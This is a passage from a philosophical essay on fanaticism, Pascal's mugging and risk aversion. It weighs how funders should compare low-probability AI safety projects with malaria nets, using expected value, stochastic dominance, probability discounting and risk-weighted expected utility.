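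Scale independence is weaker than expected value, since the square-root funder satisfies it too. But a person who believes in an upper limit already thinks that scale matters, so they have little reason to accept scale independence. Wilkinson replies that diminishing returns make sense for money or apples but not for moral value, because one more unit of value is by definition always worth one unit. That is a good reason to deny that value itself has diminishing returns, but it doesn't settle how much risk someone should take to get more of it.

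### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson is more persuaded by arguments about events that nobody can now affect. Suppose Project A has a 10% chance of saving a million people, and Project B has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000. Project A is obviously better. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a doctor in ancient Egypt saved 1,000 people, and that by coincidence this happened in exactly the cases in which Project A would succeed.

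| People saved | 10% chance | One-in-a-million chance | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the doctor | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| By Project A | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| By Project B | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| By the doctor and Project A | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| By the doctor and Project B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Over all of history, choosing Project A gives a 10% chance that 1,001,000 people are saved, and choosing Project B gives a 10.0001% chance that 1,000 are saved. If a theory is timid about these numbers, no increase in the payoff makes up for the slight drop in probability, so Project A isn't better after all. Yet the doctor's record is the same whichever project the funder chooses.

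Beckstead and Thomas set their version of this argument in a distant galaxy. The Egyptian setting comes from an older objection to the view that we should raise the average quality of all lives. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

Wilkinson's 2022 article gives a version that doesn't need the coincidence. It uses stochastic dominance, a principle that even many critics of expected value accept. The principle is that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels.

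One option saves one person for certain, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving some vast number. Neither dominates, because the first is more likely to save at least one person and the second is more likely to save at least two. The comparison can also include great uncertainty about how much good and bad there was in ancient Egypt. This uncertainty could be modeled as a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, with a scale of a million lives.

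Saving one person determines whether the world reaches a given total only if everything else falls short of that total by one life or less. The chance of that is at most about one in 3 million. If everything else falls short by any amount up to the long shot's vast payoff, the long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of making up the shortfall. With this distribution and a large enough payoff, the world is more likely to reach any given total with the long shot than with saving one person, so the long shot dominates.

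Anyone who rejects fanaticism must therefore say that some long shots are better only because of uncertainty about ancient Egypt. Wilkinson then replaces Egypt with the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less. Suppose you could spend years finding out exactly how much good that civilisation contained. If adding a known amount to every outcome never changes which option is better, you already know that, whatever you find, you will conclude that the long shot isn't better. But until you do the research, you have to say that it is. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

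### The St Petersburg game

Fanaticism leads to a paradox of its own. In the St Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads. You save two people if that happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. The expected number of people saved is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although every possible result is finite. The game is therefore better than any result it can have. However many people you save, you would rather have the chance to play a new game than keep your result. But the new game is no better than the old one was before you played. This conflicts with the plausible principle that an option is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other.

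Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory has this problem, even if it doesn't use expected values. For any payoff, fanaticism implies that there is a second so large that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers all these chances is better than any payoff it could produce. A fanatical theory can avoid this only by denying that an option is at least as good as another if it is sure to turn out at least as well, which is even harder to believe.

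Games of this kind also raise problems for the arguments about distant events. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, uses one to show that other central principles about value conflict with the principle that two prospects are equally good if they look the same from every possible person's point of view. Russell applies similar mathematics to the claim that events unaffected by a choice never change which option is better.

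In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson presents a simplified form of Russell's objection. One project has the payoffs of the St Petersburg game if a coin lands heads and does nothing if it lands tails. The other does the reverse. The two are equally good. Now suppose a distant galaxy gains exactly as many lives as the heads project would save, whether or not anyone carries it out. The table shows the chance of each total.

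| Chance | Heads project plus distant galaxy | Tails project plus distant galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0 | 2 |
| ¼ | 4 | 4 |
| ⅛ | 8 | 8 |
| … | … | … |

The tails project is now better, because half the time it gives a total of two instead of nothing. An event that neither project affects has broken the tie, and showing this required only the principle of stochastic dominance. If only the number of good lives matters, anyone who accepts that principle must therefore accept that distant events sometimes matter. This weakens the objection to timid theories that they imply the same thing.

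Russell's objection to the Indus Valley argument is more damaging. That argument assumes that you shouldn't judge an option better now if you know that you wouldn't judge it better whatever you learned. Fanaticism violates this assumption. If one of two independent St Petersburg games has slightly higher prizes, it is better by stochastic dominance. But once you learn its result, which must be finite, that result is worse than the chance to play the other game. So the assumption Wilkinson uses to support fanaticism, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false.

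Russell finds that general principles of this kind count against fanaticism, while restricted versions support it. He thinks it is too early to be confident either way.

Wilkinson replies by restricting the principle about distant events to those that are statistically independent of the options. The gain in the distant galaxy isn't independent of the heads project, since both depend on the same coin tosses, so Russell's counterexample no longer applies. The argument from thick-tailed uncertainty about Egypt still applies. Wilkinson defends the restriction on the grounds that, whatever happened in Egypt, you would face the same two options with the same amount added to every outcome. By contrast, learning the result of a St Petersburg game changes the options themselves.

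The reply preserves an argument for fanaticism, but only with a very strong premise, the restricted principle. As Wilkinson acknowledges, this principle and stochastic dominance together imply almost everything that expected value theory does, including indifference to risk at ordinary odds. Anyone who would rather save 400 people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving 1,000 has a reason to reject that premise.

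### Infinite payoffs

Fanaticism also implies that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, outweighs finite payoffs in every decision. If you prefer a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of some huge but finite number of good lives to saving a billion people for certain, you should also prefer the same chance of infinitely many good lives, since that would be even better. The same reasoning works for any probability above zero and any finite number of people saved.

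Wilkinson accepts this result. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on malaria nets that are certain to save one life, or on research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson concludes that the research is the better choice, however small the chance.

Beckstead and Thomas think the practical effects might be limited, because helping humanity to survive and flourish is probably also the best way to reach an infinite payoff, if one is possible. But the reasons for ordinary choices would become strange. The main reason not to smoke would be that you might live long enough for somebody to discover how to give you infinite happiness. They also imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. If its members were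 fanatical, they would probably spend nearly everything they had, perhaps forever, on looking for one instead of building a utopia.

A funder who is unsure whether fanaticism is true may still end up fanatical. One popular approach to moral uncertainty maximizes expected utility across rival moral theories, weighting each theory by how likely the funder thinks it is. If one of the theories sets no upper limit on utility, the weighted total has no upper limit either, so the funder ends up fanatical however little they believe that theory. Beckstead and Thomas note that this could equally be a reason to reject the approach.

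### Where AI safety projects stand

How much these problems affect an AI safety project depends on how many lives its supporters need to count to justify it. The table shows the chance of success a $1 million project would need to match malaria nets, which save about 182 lives for the same money.

| Lives at stake | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| The 8.2 billion people alive now | 1 in 45 million |
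| Those and 100 billion people in future generations | 1 in 600 million |
| Ten quadrillion people over the next billion years | 1 in 55 trillion |
| A 1% chance of 10⁵² people | 1 in 5.5 × 10⁴⁷ |

A project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing everyone's death saves 45 times as many lives in expectation as the nets, even without counting future people. A funder can choose it without being fanatical. A timid funder might count each life saved in full up to a trillion and give no weight to any beyond that. This funder would value Bostrom's one-in-10²⁰ reduction in risk at a hundred-millionth of a life, but would still value the one-in-a-million project at 8,200 lives.

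The limit does have the drawbacks described above. For example, if it applied to all the good lives in the universe, news of a trillion people flourishing in another galaxy would make it worthless to save everyone on Earth.

A funder could also reject the one-in-a-million project, but would need a reason other than distrust of astronomical numbers. The catastrophe would kill 45 million times as many people as the nets would save. To prefer the nets, the funder would have to treat the catastrophe as less than a million times as bad as the 182 deaths the nets would prevent, or ignore one-in-a-million chances altogether.

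A project with a one-in-10²⁰ chance, by contrast, saves less than one ten-billionth of a life in expectation if we count only people alive now. It can match the nets only if more than 10²² lives are at stake, so its supporters must either accept fanaticism or set the upper limit on value extraordinarily high. Many cases lie in between. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance needs about 182 billion lives at stake to match the nets, which requires counting future generations but not galaxies full of people.

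The argument of Balfour's mugger also depends on counting future people. If we count only the 8.2 billion people alive now, spending $5 on the pint saves about eight millionths of a life in expectation, and spending it on malaria nets would do about 110 times as much good.

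## Is one in a million too small to count?

A funder could also refuse the $1 million project on the grounds that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to influence a decision, however many lives are at stake. This objection applies even to projects that a timid funder could otherwise accept, because it doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people. But anyone who raises it has to explain why people seem to act on chances that small all the time.

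### Everyday long shots

Gregory Lewis, who works on reducing existential risks, collected examples in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Airliners can fly and land on their remaining engine, so a failure almost never causes a fatal crash. The latest such crashes he found were in the 1990s, and he considers one in a million flights a comfortable upper limit on their rate. Pilots still practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. A pilot who skipped the practice would probably cope anyway, so each precaution makes only a tiny difference to the chance of a crash.

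Similarly, people admire thorough building inspectors, even though perhaps one building in a million, or fewer, collapses each year and a careless inspection rarely causes a collapse. Most people are also glad that someone is watching for "planet killer" asteroids, although the chance of one hitting Earth is only about one in a million to one in 10 million per century.

Voting can involve even smaller chances. Some early research put a voter's chance of deciding an election at k divided by the number of voters, where k is between 1 and 10 and is higher in closer elections. With 100 million voters, the chance is at best one in 10 million. Suppose the better party would do $200 worth of good for each of 300 million people. At those odds, the voter's own expected gain is a tiny fraction of a cent, but the combined expected gain for everyone is $6,000, which is well worth an hour at the polling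 station. This argument for voting in a large election would fail if chances below one in a million counted for nothing.

Lewis concedes that people may do too much to guard against unlikely disasters. Slightly laxer airline safety might be worth an extra disaster or two a year, and the people who track asteroids might do more good elsewhere. If so, he argues, these efforts are mistaken because their benefits don't justify the resources they use, not because the chances are too small to consider.

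The calculation does give different results in different cases. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, removing a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that kills 200 people is worth $2,000 per flight. Asteroid defence looks worse. If an impact killed all 8.2 billion people alive, the higher of the two rates would mean 82 expected deaths a year. Valuing each life at what it costs to save one with malaria nets, removing the danger entirely would be worth about $450,000 a year, less than the cost of a test mission to deflect an asteroid. Counting future generations or smaller asteroids would raise that figure.

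The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the similar example of wearing a seatbelt on a 500-mile drive, which protects against a roughly one-in-a-million chance of dying. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that fastening a seatbelt takes almost no effort, so the example doesn't show that people should make large sacrifices at those odds. This is fair, since a funder who backs the $1 million long shot gives up the 182 lives that nets would save. But if a one-in-a-million chance didn't matter, even fastening the belt would be a waste of effort. The example is therefore evidence against ignoring such chances, though it doesn't settle how much to spend on them.

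Lewis limits his argument to chances of about one in a million and above. He thinks it is reasonable to call a chance of one in 10 billion Pascalian, and accepts that ordinary reasoning may not apply at around one in 10⁶⁰.

### Discounting small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed solving the St Petersburg game by treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), where he calls it Nicolausian discounting. He argues that in some situations, people who always maximize expected utility will very likely end up needlessly poor and close to death.

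To discount small probabilities, a funder drops every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and then calculates expected value as usual. The choice between the two projects then depends on the threshold. If it is one in 100,000, the $1 million long shot is worth nothing, and the funder should choose the modest project, which is still worth 90 lives. If it is one in 10 million, the long shot is still worth 8,200 lives, and the funder should choose it instead.

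Monton thinks people should discount small probabilities. Nicholas Smith defended a similar view in 2014, but the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek notes in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* that Smith held only that people may discount them. On Smith's view, a funder could rationally either reject the long shot or support it.

There is no agreed threshold for ignoring a small probability. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith describes two ways risk managers decide whether a risk is "de minimis", or small enough to ignore. Some experts propose a single number for every decision, which critics call arbitrary. Others compare the risk with those people already run in daily life. If people accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying on a long drive, for example, regulators might ignore a food additive that adds no more risk than that. But everyday risks vary from place to place, and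 people don't always ignore them. They wear seatbelts, for example, to reduce the risk of driving.

Martin Smith suggests setting the threshold by working backwards from cases where the right choice seems clear. It should be high enough to let you keep your wallet when a stranger threatens a nuclear war, and low enough to make you take real dangers seriously, which leaves an enormous range. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses one in a million in its examples, rejects one in 100,000 as implausibly high, and readily accepts ignoring odds of one in 10²⁰. All of these are far below the one in 2,000 at which Yudkowsky would decline to start a long project.

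### Splitting a programme into steps

With any threshold, a funder's decision can depend on whether it assesses a programme as a whole or in parts. Suppose a $1 billion AI safety programme has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing the death of everyone alive. It consists of 10,000 grants of $100,000, each of which adds one in 10 million to the chance of success. Suppose also that the funder ignores chances below one in a million. The programme as a whole passes that threshold and saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, about 45 times as many as nets would save for the same money. But if the funder considers one grant at a time, it rejects all 10,000 because each falls below the threshold.

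Expected value doesn't have this problem. Each grant saves 820 lives in expectation, and 10,000 grants save 8.2 million, so the answer is the same whether the funder decides once or 10,000 times.

A funder can also split up the outcomes of a single action. In an example from Martin Smith, you want to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like yours has asbestos in its walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. If you ignore chances below one in 15,000, you have to consider the one-in-10,000 chance of releasing asbestos. But if you list blue and brown asbestos separately, each has a chance of one in 20,000, and you can ignore both. Similarly, a project with a one-in-500,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe at one of four AI companies has a chance of only one in 2 million at each of them.

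Always using the most detailed description doesn't solve the problem. If you distinguish every possible quantity and chemical mixture of dust, each result of drilling, including the harmless ones, becomes too unlikely to count, and you have no outcomes left to evaluate. Another philosopher, Chad Lee-Stronach, suggested ignoring an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome. That always leaves something to evaluate, but if the description divides everything into equally unlikely outcomes, you can't ignore any of them, and the rule gives the same answers as expected value. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every rule for ignoring improbable possibilities depends on how people divide them up.

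*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes grouping outcomes before discounting them, but only if they are similarly valuable. Blue and brown asbestos would count as one outcome, and so would preventing the same catastrophe at any of four companies. Without the similarity requirement, a trivial outcome could raise an enormous one above the threshold. Suppose a gamble has a one-in-1.5-million chance of saving ten million people and the same chance of saving one person. Together, the two outcomes have a probability above one in a million. But someone who would ignore the chance of saving ten million people on its own has no reason to count it just because the gamble might also save one person.

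Monton's idea of a gradual discount softens the threshold, but it means that splitting a programme can lower its value even when no step falls below the threshold. In an invented example, a funder subtracts one in a million from every probability and ignores whatever falls to zero or below. The one-in-1,000 programme then keeps 99.9% of its value. If the funder divides it into 500 steps worth two in a million each, every step counts as only one in a million, and together they are worth about half as much as before.

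More elaborate rules also have problems. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting either gives verdicts much like those of fanaticism or produces circular preferences, where you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help. The choice is much the same as in the devil's offers, where avoiding fanaticism also meant accepting timidity or non-transitivity.

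### Applying the threshold to the whole plan

One reply is that funders should apply the threshold to a whole plan, not to each step. Monton recommends judging repeated decisions together, and *Some thoughts on fanaticism* tries to show how. If a 500-mile drive has a one-in-a-million chance of death, each mile adds about one in 500 million. A driver with a threshold of one in 100 million would wear a seatbelt if they considered the whole drive, but not if they decided separately at each mile. The essay suggests that drivers consider their lifelong habit instead. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, which is above any plausible threshold.

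Lewis makes a similar point about crossing the road. He puts the chance of serious injury from crossing without looking at roughly eight in a million. Someone who did it once a day for 70 years would have nearly a one-in-five chance of being seriously injured. He therefore suggests that a chance is large enough to count if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the risk.

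On this reply, the $1 billion AI safety programme has large enough odds to count, because its 10,000 grants together have a one-in-1,000 chance of success. The reply also gives a sensible answer in Thornley's alley, where extra wallets don't make the stranger's claim any more likely to be true, so the odds for the whole plan are still too small. A funder would still need expected value to choose among the grants, since a good programme can include worthless ones.

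Deciding what belongs to the plan is harder. One reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* pointed out that drivers can influence their own future driving but have very little influence over humanity's strategy for avoiding extinction. The reader also asked who belongs to the group, and whether it includes the people creating the danger. The author tentatively suggested including everyone who takes the same action. Another reader asked whether someone who will travel 250 miles by car and 250 by bicycle should add the two risks together. The author thought so, and was inclined to group all decisions that might kill you.

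The second reader then imagined that all 8 billion people on Earth must choose between a trivial inconvenience and a one-in-a-million chance of something terribly painful. Everyone agrees that 8,000 people suffering the pain would be worse than 8 billion suffering the inconvenience. But everyone also ignores risks below a threshold just above one in a million, so they all accept the risk, and about 8,000 people suffer. The author replied that everybody had acted rationally and the 8,000 were unlucky. The author was much more inclined to add the chances together, though, if each person could protect somebody else instead. The reader found it strange to treat a risk to yourself so differently from the same risk to another person.

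Even if the distinction is sound, it favours AI safety projects, because their funders act mostly to protect other people. But it is unclear how much the plan should include. If it includes everything that anyone does to protect others, very few projects will fall below the threshold, and the rule will give almost the same answers as expected value. If it includes only closely connected work, similar projects will get very different results. A $100,000 grant from the $1 billion programme passes, but a self-contained $100,000 project with the same one-in-10-million chance of preventing the same catastrophe fails. Each saves 820 lives in expectation, and it is hard to see why the rule should count those lives only when the money comes from the larger programme.

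### Well-grounded and invented probabilities

In the comments on Lewis's post, a reader named Richard proposed that small chances are Pascalian only if they are both ridiculously tiny and poorly supported by evidence. He gave the example of larger and larger elections. Each voter's chance of deciding the result shrinks, but the number of people affected grows at about the same rate, so voting seems to remain about as worthwhile however large the election gets.

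If good statistical models gave a new asteroid-tracking programme a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, Richard would again say that people should use that number in the calculation. They may still reject the programme because it does too little good for its cost. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 8.2 billion people is worth less than a hundredth of a life, and malaria nets would do that much good for about $45.

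A mugger's claim is different because the listener has to invent a probability, which could easily be wrong by many powers of ten. Richard cited Karnofsky's argument that a sceptical prior should sharply reduce such estimates. Lewis agreed that the evidence matters, but preferred to account for it in the estimate itself. He wrote that someone who finds the danger from AI outlandish might reasonably lower their probability by several powers of ten, but should then accept the result without discounting it further.

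The evidence for an AI safety project's odds of success is stronger than the evidence for the mugger's claim but weaker than that for the asteroid programme. Records of how often similar teams meet their aims can support parts of the estimate, but no frequency data can support the final figure. By Richard's test, a one-in-a-million estimate isn't Pascalian, because it isn't ridiculously tiny. A one-in-a-trillion estimate built from the same guesses would probably be Pascalian.

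Lewis's way of handling weak evidence has the advantage of counting it only once. Suppose a funder lowers the $1 million project's estimated chance of success from one in a million to one in 20 million because the evidence is poor. The project still saves 410 lives in expectation, more than twice as many as nets. If the funder then ignores the project because one in 20 million is below the threshold, they have penalized it twice for the same weak evidence.

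### Outlandish outcomes

Kaczmarek thinks neither the size of the probability nor the size of the payoff explains what is wrong with a mugging. He compares two offers, each made in return for his pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a magic spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value. He would refuse Mugger and accept Moonshot, and he thinks any minimally considerate person would accept Moonshot too.

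His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles is merely unlikely, whereas the spell is outlandish. A cold snap next week would fit our understanding of the world, but a working spell would force us to abandon it. Kaczmarek first considers letting people ignore any outcome that would require a big enough change to their picture of the world, but finds that this would let them ignore too much. Suppose you are equally unsure between two theories of physics, and a device in your garage will destroy the world if one of them is true. The disaster might look absurd if you assume the other theory, but you obviously shouldn't turn the device on.

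He therefore defines an outcome as outlandish if it can happen only under theories of the world that together have a tiny share of your confidence. You may ignore such outcomes, but you don't have to. Promising more doesn't help a mugger, because a large enough promise would exceed anything a person could do in the world as we understand it.

By this standard, most AI safety projects are much more like Moonshot than Mugger. The deception test, for example, could prevent a catastrophe without any magic. That outcome would be outlandish only to someone almost certain that AI could never kill everyone, which is not the median view in the 2024 survey of AI researchers. But the standard is less useful against muggers whose stories involve no magic. The stranger in Balfour's pub talks about a plague, a vaccine and an electricity bill, and it isn't obvious whether his story conflicts with our understanding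 of the world or is just very unlikely.

Martin Smith's proposal also relies on something other than probability. He points out that you might drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, despite a small chance of killing someone on the way. You wouldn't get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death, no matter how many tickets there were. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill than the drive, so no probability threshold can let you ignore the possible death from the drive but not the one from the lottery.

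He suggests that the two cases differ because a fatal crash would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes, while the drawing of the marked ticket would not, since some ticket had to come up. The more explanation an outcome would need, the lower what he calls its "normic" risk. In his theory, normic risk determines which outcomes you may ignore, and ordinary probabilities determine how much weight to give the rest.

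This solves the worst of the splitting problem. "Blue or brown asbestos" needs only as much explanation as whichever of the two is easier to explain. So if you can't ignore the combined outcome, at least one of its parts can't be ignored either, however finely you divide it.

The same feature causes a problem that Martin Smith acknowledges. Suppose 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any of them fails. Each support is reliable, so its failure would need a special explanation, and so would the collapse of the roof. His theory may therefore let you ignore the possibility of collapse when deciding whether to move in. But if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has about an 18% chance of collapsing.

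That is a serious weakness in a rule for judging safety work, which often guards against failures that would need a special explanation. An airline could argue that engine failures are abnormal and stop preparing for them. An AI company that needed all 20 of its reliable safeguards to hold could dismiss a considerable danger in the same way. A stricter threshold would avoid these results, but Martin Smith admits that adjusting it just for such cases would seem ad hoc. Kaczmarek's test gives better results in these cases, because a failed engine or safeguard is compatible with our understanding of the world. Kaczmarek also suspects that Martin Smith's theory would let people ignore the chance of snow in Moonshot.

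### How uncertainty about the world sets a threshold

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, the principle Wilkinson used to defend fanaticism. Tarsney proposes that you may choose any option that no other option dominates. This sounds very permissive. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of saving two people and a 50% chance of causing one death. The gamble is more likely than doing nothing to save two people, but doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death, so neither dominates and you may choose either.

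That changes if you care about the total value in the world and are very uncertain how much there is apart from your choice. Pick any total. The gamble affects whether the world reaches it in two ways:

- It lifts the world to that total if it saves two people and everything else falls short by two lives or less.
- It drops the world below that total if it causes a death and everything else reaches the total with less than one life to spare.

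The gamble has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing, but the range of starting points from which a win would lift the world to the total is twice as wide as the range from which a loss would drop it below. If you are so uncertain about the starting point that neighbouring totals are about equally likely, the gamble is roughly twice as likely to lift the world to the total as to drop it below. This holds for every total, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

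To illustrate this, Tarsney deliberately assumes only a little uncertainty. You are 95% sure that the value of everything else lies within a range 1,000 lives wide. He keeps the 50% chance of causing one death and varies the chance of saving people. The table shows how high that chance must be for the gamble to beat doing nothing.

| People the gamble might save | Chance needed for higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
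|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.3% |

For the ordinary gamble, dominance gives almost the same answer as expected value. For the longer shot, the chance of success has to be about 12 times higher than the expected-value threshold before dominance requires you to take the gamble. Between those two thresholds, the gamble has the higher expected value, but you may still decline it.

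Tarsney then compares saving one person for certain with a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. The long shot can dominate only if its probability is above a threshold, roughly one divided by the width of your uncertainty. This width is the size, in lives, of the narrowest range with an even chance of containing the value of everything else. He thinks we can safely assume it is at least a billion lives, which makes the threshold one in a billion or lower. Below the threshold, the long shot isn't compulsory, however many lives it might save. At odds of one in 10³⁰, for example, you may save the one person instead, even if the long shot has a far higher expected value.

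One in a million is a thousand times higher than one in a billion, but the project's $1 million could save more than one life if spent on nets. The threshold rises in proportion to the number of people you could save for certain. If the nets were sure to save 182 people, the threshold would be roughly one in 5 million, still assuming a width of a billion lives. The project's one-in-a-million chance is above that, so a funder who trusts the estimate of its odds must choose it over the nets.

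Splitting the $1 billion programme into $100,000 grants doesn't change the verdict either. Spending $100,000 on nets would save only about 18 lives, so the threshold for each grant is around one in 50 million, and its one-in-10-million chance is above that. Spending the full $1 billion on nets would save about 182,000 lives, so the threshold for the whole programme is around one in 5,000, and its one-in-1,000 chance is also above that.

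These verdicts depend on how uncertain the funder is about the rest of the world. In Tarsney's small example, the threshold is about one in a few hundred even when the alternative saves only one person, so a one-in-a-million project would be optional. For the project to be compulsory when the alternative saves 182 lives, the width of the funder's uncertainty must be at least a few hundred million lives. Anyone who counts all the good and bad in human history is probably more uncertain than that, even ignoring other galaxies.

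Tarsney thinks the width should be much greater than a billion lives, because the universe is far larger than the part we can observe and has no known upper limit. The threshold would then fall well below one in a billion, and some gambles that seem Pascalian would become compulsory. He accepts this because he trusts stochastic dominance more than intuitions about tiny probabilities. But a funder's duty to support a long shot can then depend on the size of the universe, which is close to what Wilkinson found absurd about the Indus Valley. The argument also assumes that the funder cares about the total value in the world. If a funder cares only about the lives their own grant saves, uncertainty about everything else does not affect the choice, and dominance leaves the one-in-a-million project optional.

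## Risk aversion and the wish to make a difference

A funder who turns down the $1 million project may call it too risky. This could mean they fear that the world will turn out badly, or that their own money will achieve nothing. Fear of a bad outcome for the world can make a project that prevents catastrophes look better than its expected value suggests, while fear of achieving nothing makes any project with low odds of success look much worse.

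### Risk-weighted expected utility

Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility (REU), a rule that lets a risk-averse chooser give good outcomes less weight than that. The chooser ranks the outcomes from worst to best and starts with the value of the worst. They then add each step up to the next outcome, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that far:

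REU = v₁ + r(P₂)(v₂ − v₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as vᵢ, and r rises from 0 for an impossible outcome to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance counts as 25% and a 10% chance counts as 1%.

*Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) describes a choice between two units of utility for certain and a 50% chance of five. Expected utility favours the gamble, by 2.5 to 2. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1.25, so the chooser takes the certain two units. According to the post, both choices are rational. The funder whose utility was the square root of the number of lives saved was cautious because they cared less about each extra life, but someone who follows Buchak's rule can count every life in full and still avoid the gamble.

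### The same rule applied to the world and to the grant

Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, and the project raises that chance by one in a million. For a funder who applies r(p) = p² to the state of the world, the weight on survival rises from 0.25 (0.5²) to about 0.250001 (0.500001²), an increase of about one in a million. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, that increase is worth about 8,200 lives, the same as the project's expected value.

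A funder who applies the rule to the project's own effect gets a very different answer. Squaring the project's one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone gives one in a trillion, which reduces the 8,200 expected lives to 0.0082. The modest project, with its 90% chance of saving 100 people, is still worth 81 lives.

For the funder who cares about the world, the result depends on how likely survival already is.

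| Chance of survival without the project | Rise in weighted value | Equivalent in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 in 100 million | 164 |
| 50% | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| 90% | 1.8 in a million | 14,760 |

A cautious person will pay extra to insure against a catastrophe when survival is likely, because the catastrophe would be a rare disaster. If survival has only a 1% chance, the project is more like an extra lottery ticket, since it adds to a small chance of a good outcome. The 164 lives in the top row are slightly fewer than the 182 that malaria nets would save for the same money. But if the catastrophe would soon kill those 182 people too, nets help only if humanity survives, and under the rule the nets are worth about 0.02 lives.

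Even very slight risk aversion about one's own effect is enough to reject the project. In Zhao's disease case, many people would rather save 400 people for certain than take a 50% chance of saving 1,000. If r is a power of p, that choice requires an exponent of at least 1.32. At that exponent, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8.2 billion people is worth about 96 lives, roughly half of what the nets offer. Counting future generations can reverse the result, because the project matches the nets if about 16 billion lives are at stake. With an exponent of 2, matching them would take 182 trillion.

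### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak applies her theory to charitable giving by comparing three kinds of programme. A steady programme, such as distributing malaria nets, does a little good almost whatever happens. Existential insurance makes a terrible outcome less likely, and an existential lottery ticket makes a wonderful outcome more likely. In her example, the terrible outcome is worth −100, the ordinary one 0 and the wonderful one 100, and each programme adds one unit of expected value.

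Suppose the terrible and wonderful outcomes each have a 10% chance. With r(p) = p², the insurance adds 1.81 units, the steady programme 1.00 and the lottery ticket 0.21. Someone who likes risk would rank them in the opposite order. The steady programme comes second either way, so aversion to a bad world is not a reason to prefer a small, sure effect over insurance with the same expected value.

Not knowing the probabilities can be a reason to prefer the steady programme to the insurance. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for gambles whose probabilities are well established. Suppose the insurance's effect could be anywhere from zero to twice the best estimate, and a donor gives the pessimistic end of that range three-quarters of the weight. If the donor also uses r(p) = p², the insurance is worth about 0.91 units, slightly less than the steady programme. Most AI safety projects have very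 uncertain effects, so a donor who dislikes both bad outcomes and unknown probabilities has to decide which matters more.

### The case for wanting to make a difference

Many donors seem to care about the difference they make themselves. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. She thinks reducing the risk of extinction has the highest expected value, but that her donation has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction. Many people in her position would rather fund global health.

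One reason people resist projects with low odds of success is that they want their sacrifices to mean something. If Evie's donation saves a child, she has done something significant with her life, but if it changes nothing, she has given up the money for nothing. This is why Monton thinks an altruist need not maximize expected value when the odds are so low. The concern need not be selfish, since people also object when somebody else's foundation spends a fortune on something that will almost certainly fail. People also tend to judge actions partly by their results. For example, a drunk driver who kills a child usually gets more blame than one who gets home safely.

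Another defence is that donors know much more about the effects of their own gifts than about how good the world is overall. This is true, but it doesn't support extra caution. Someone maximizing expected value can also ignore the rest of the world, because adding the same background value to every option doesn't change which has the highest expected value.

### What Greaves and colleagues object to

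Greaves and colleagues argue that these preferences are not purely benevolent, since a benevolent person wants the world to be better, whoever improves it. They describe a passer-by who jumps into a pond to save a child before a more capable rescuer can. She gets to be the one who saves the child, but she makes the child less safe. A more careful definition avoids this problem by measuring the difference a person makes against what would have happened if they had done nothing, so the passer-by would do more good by standing aside.

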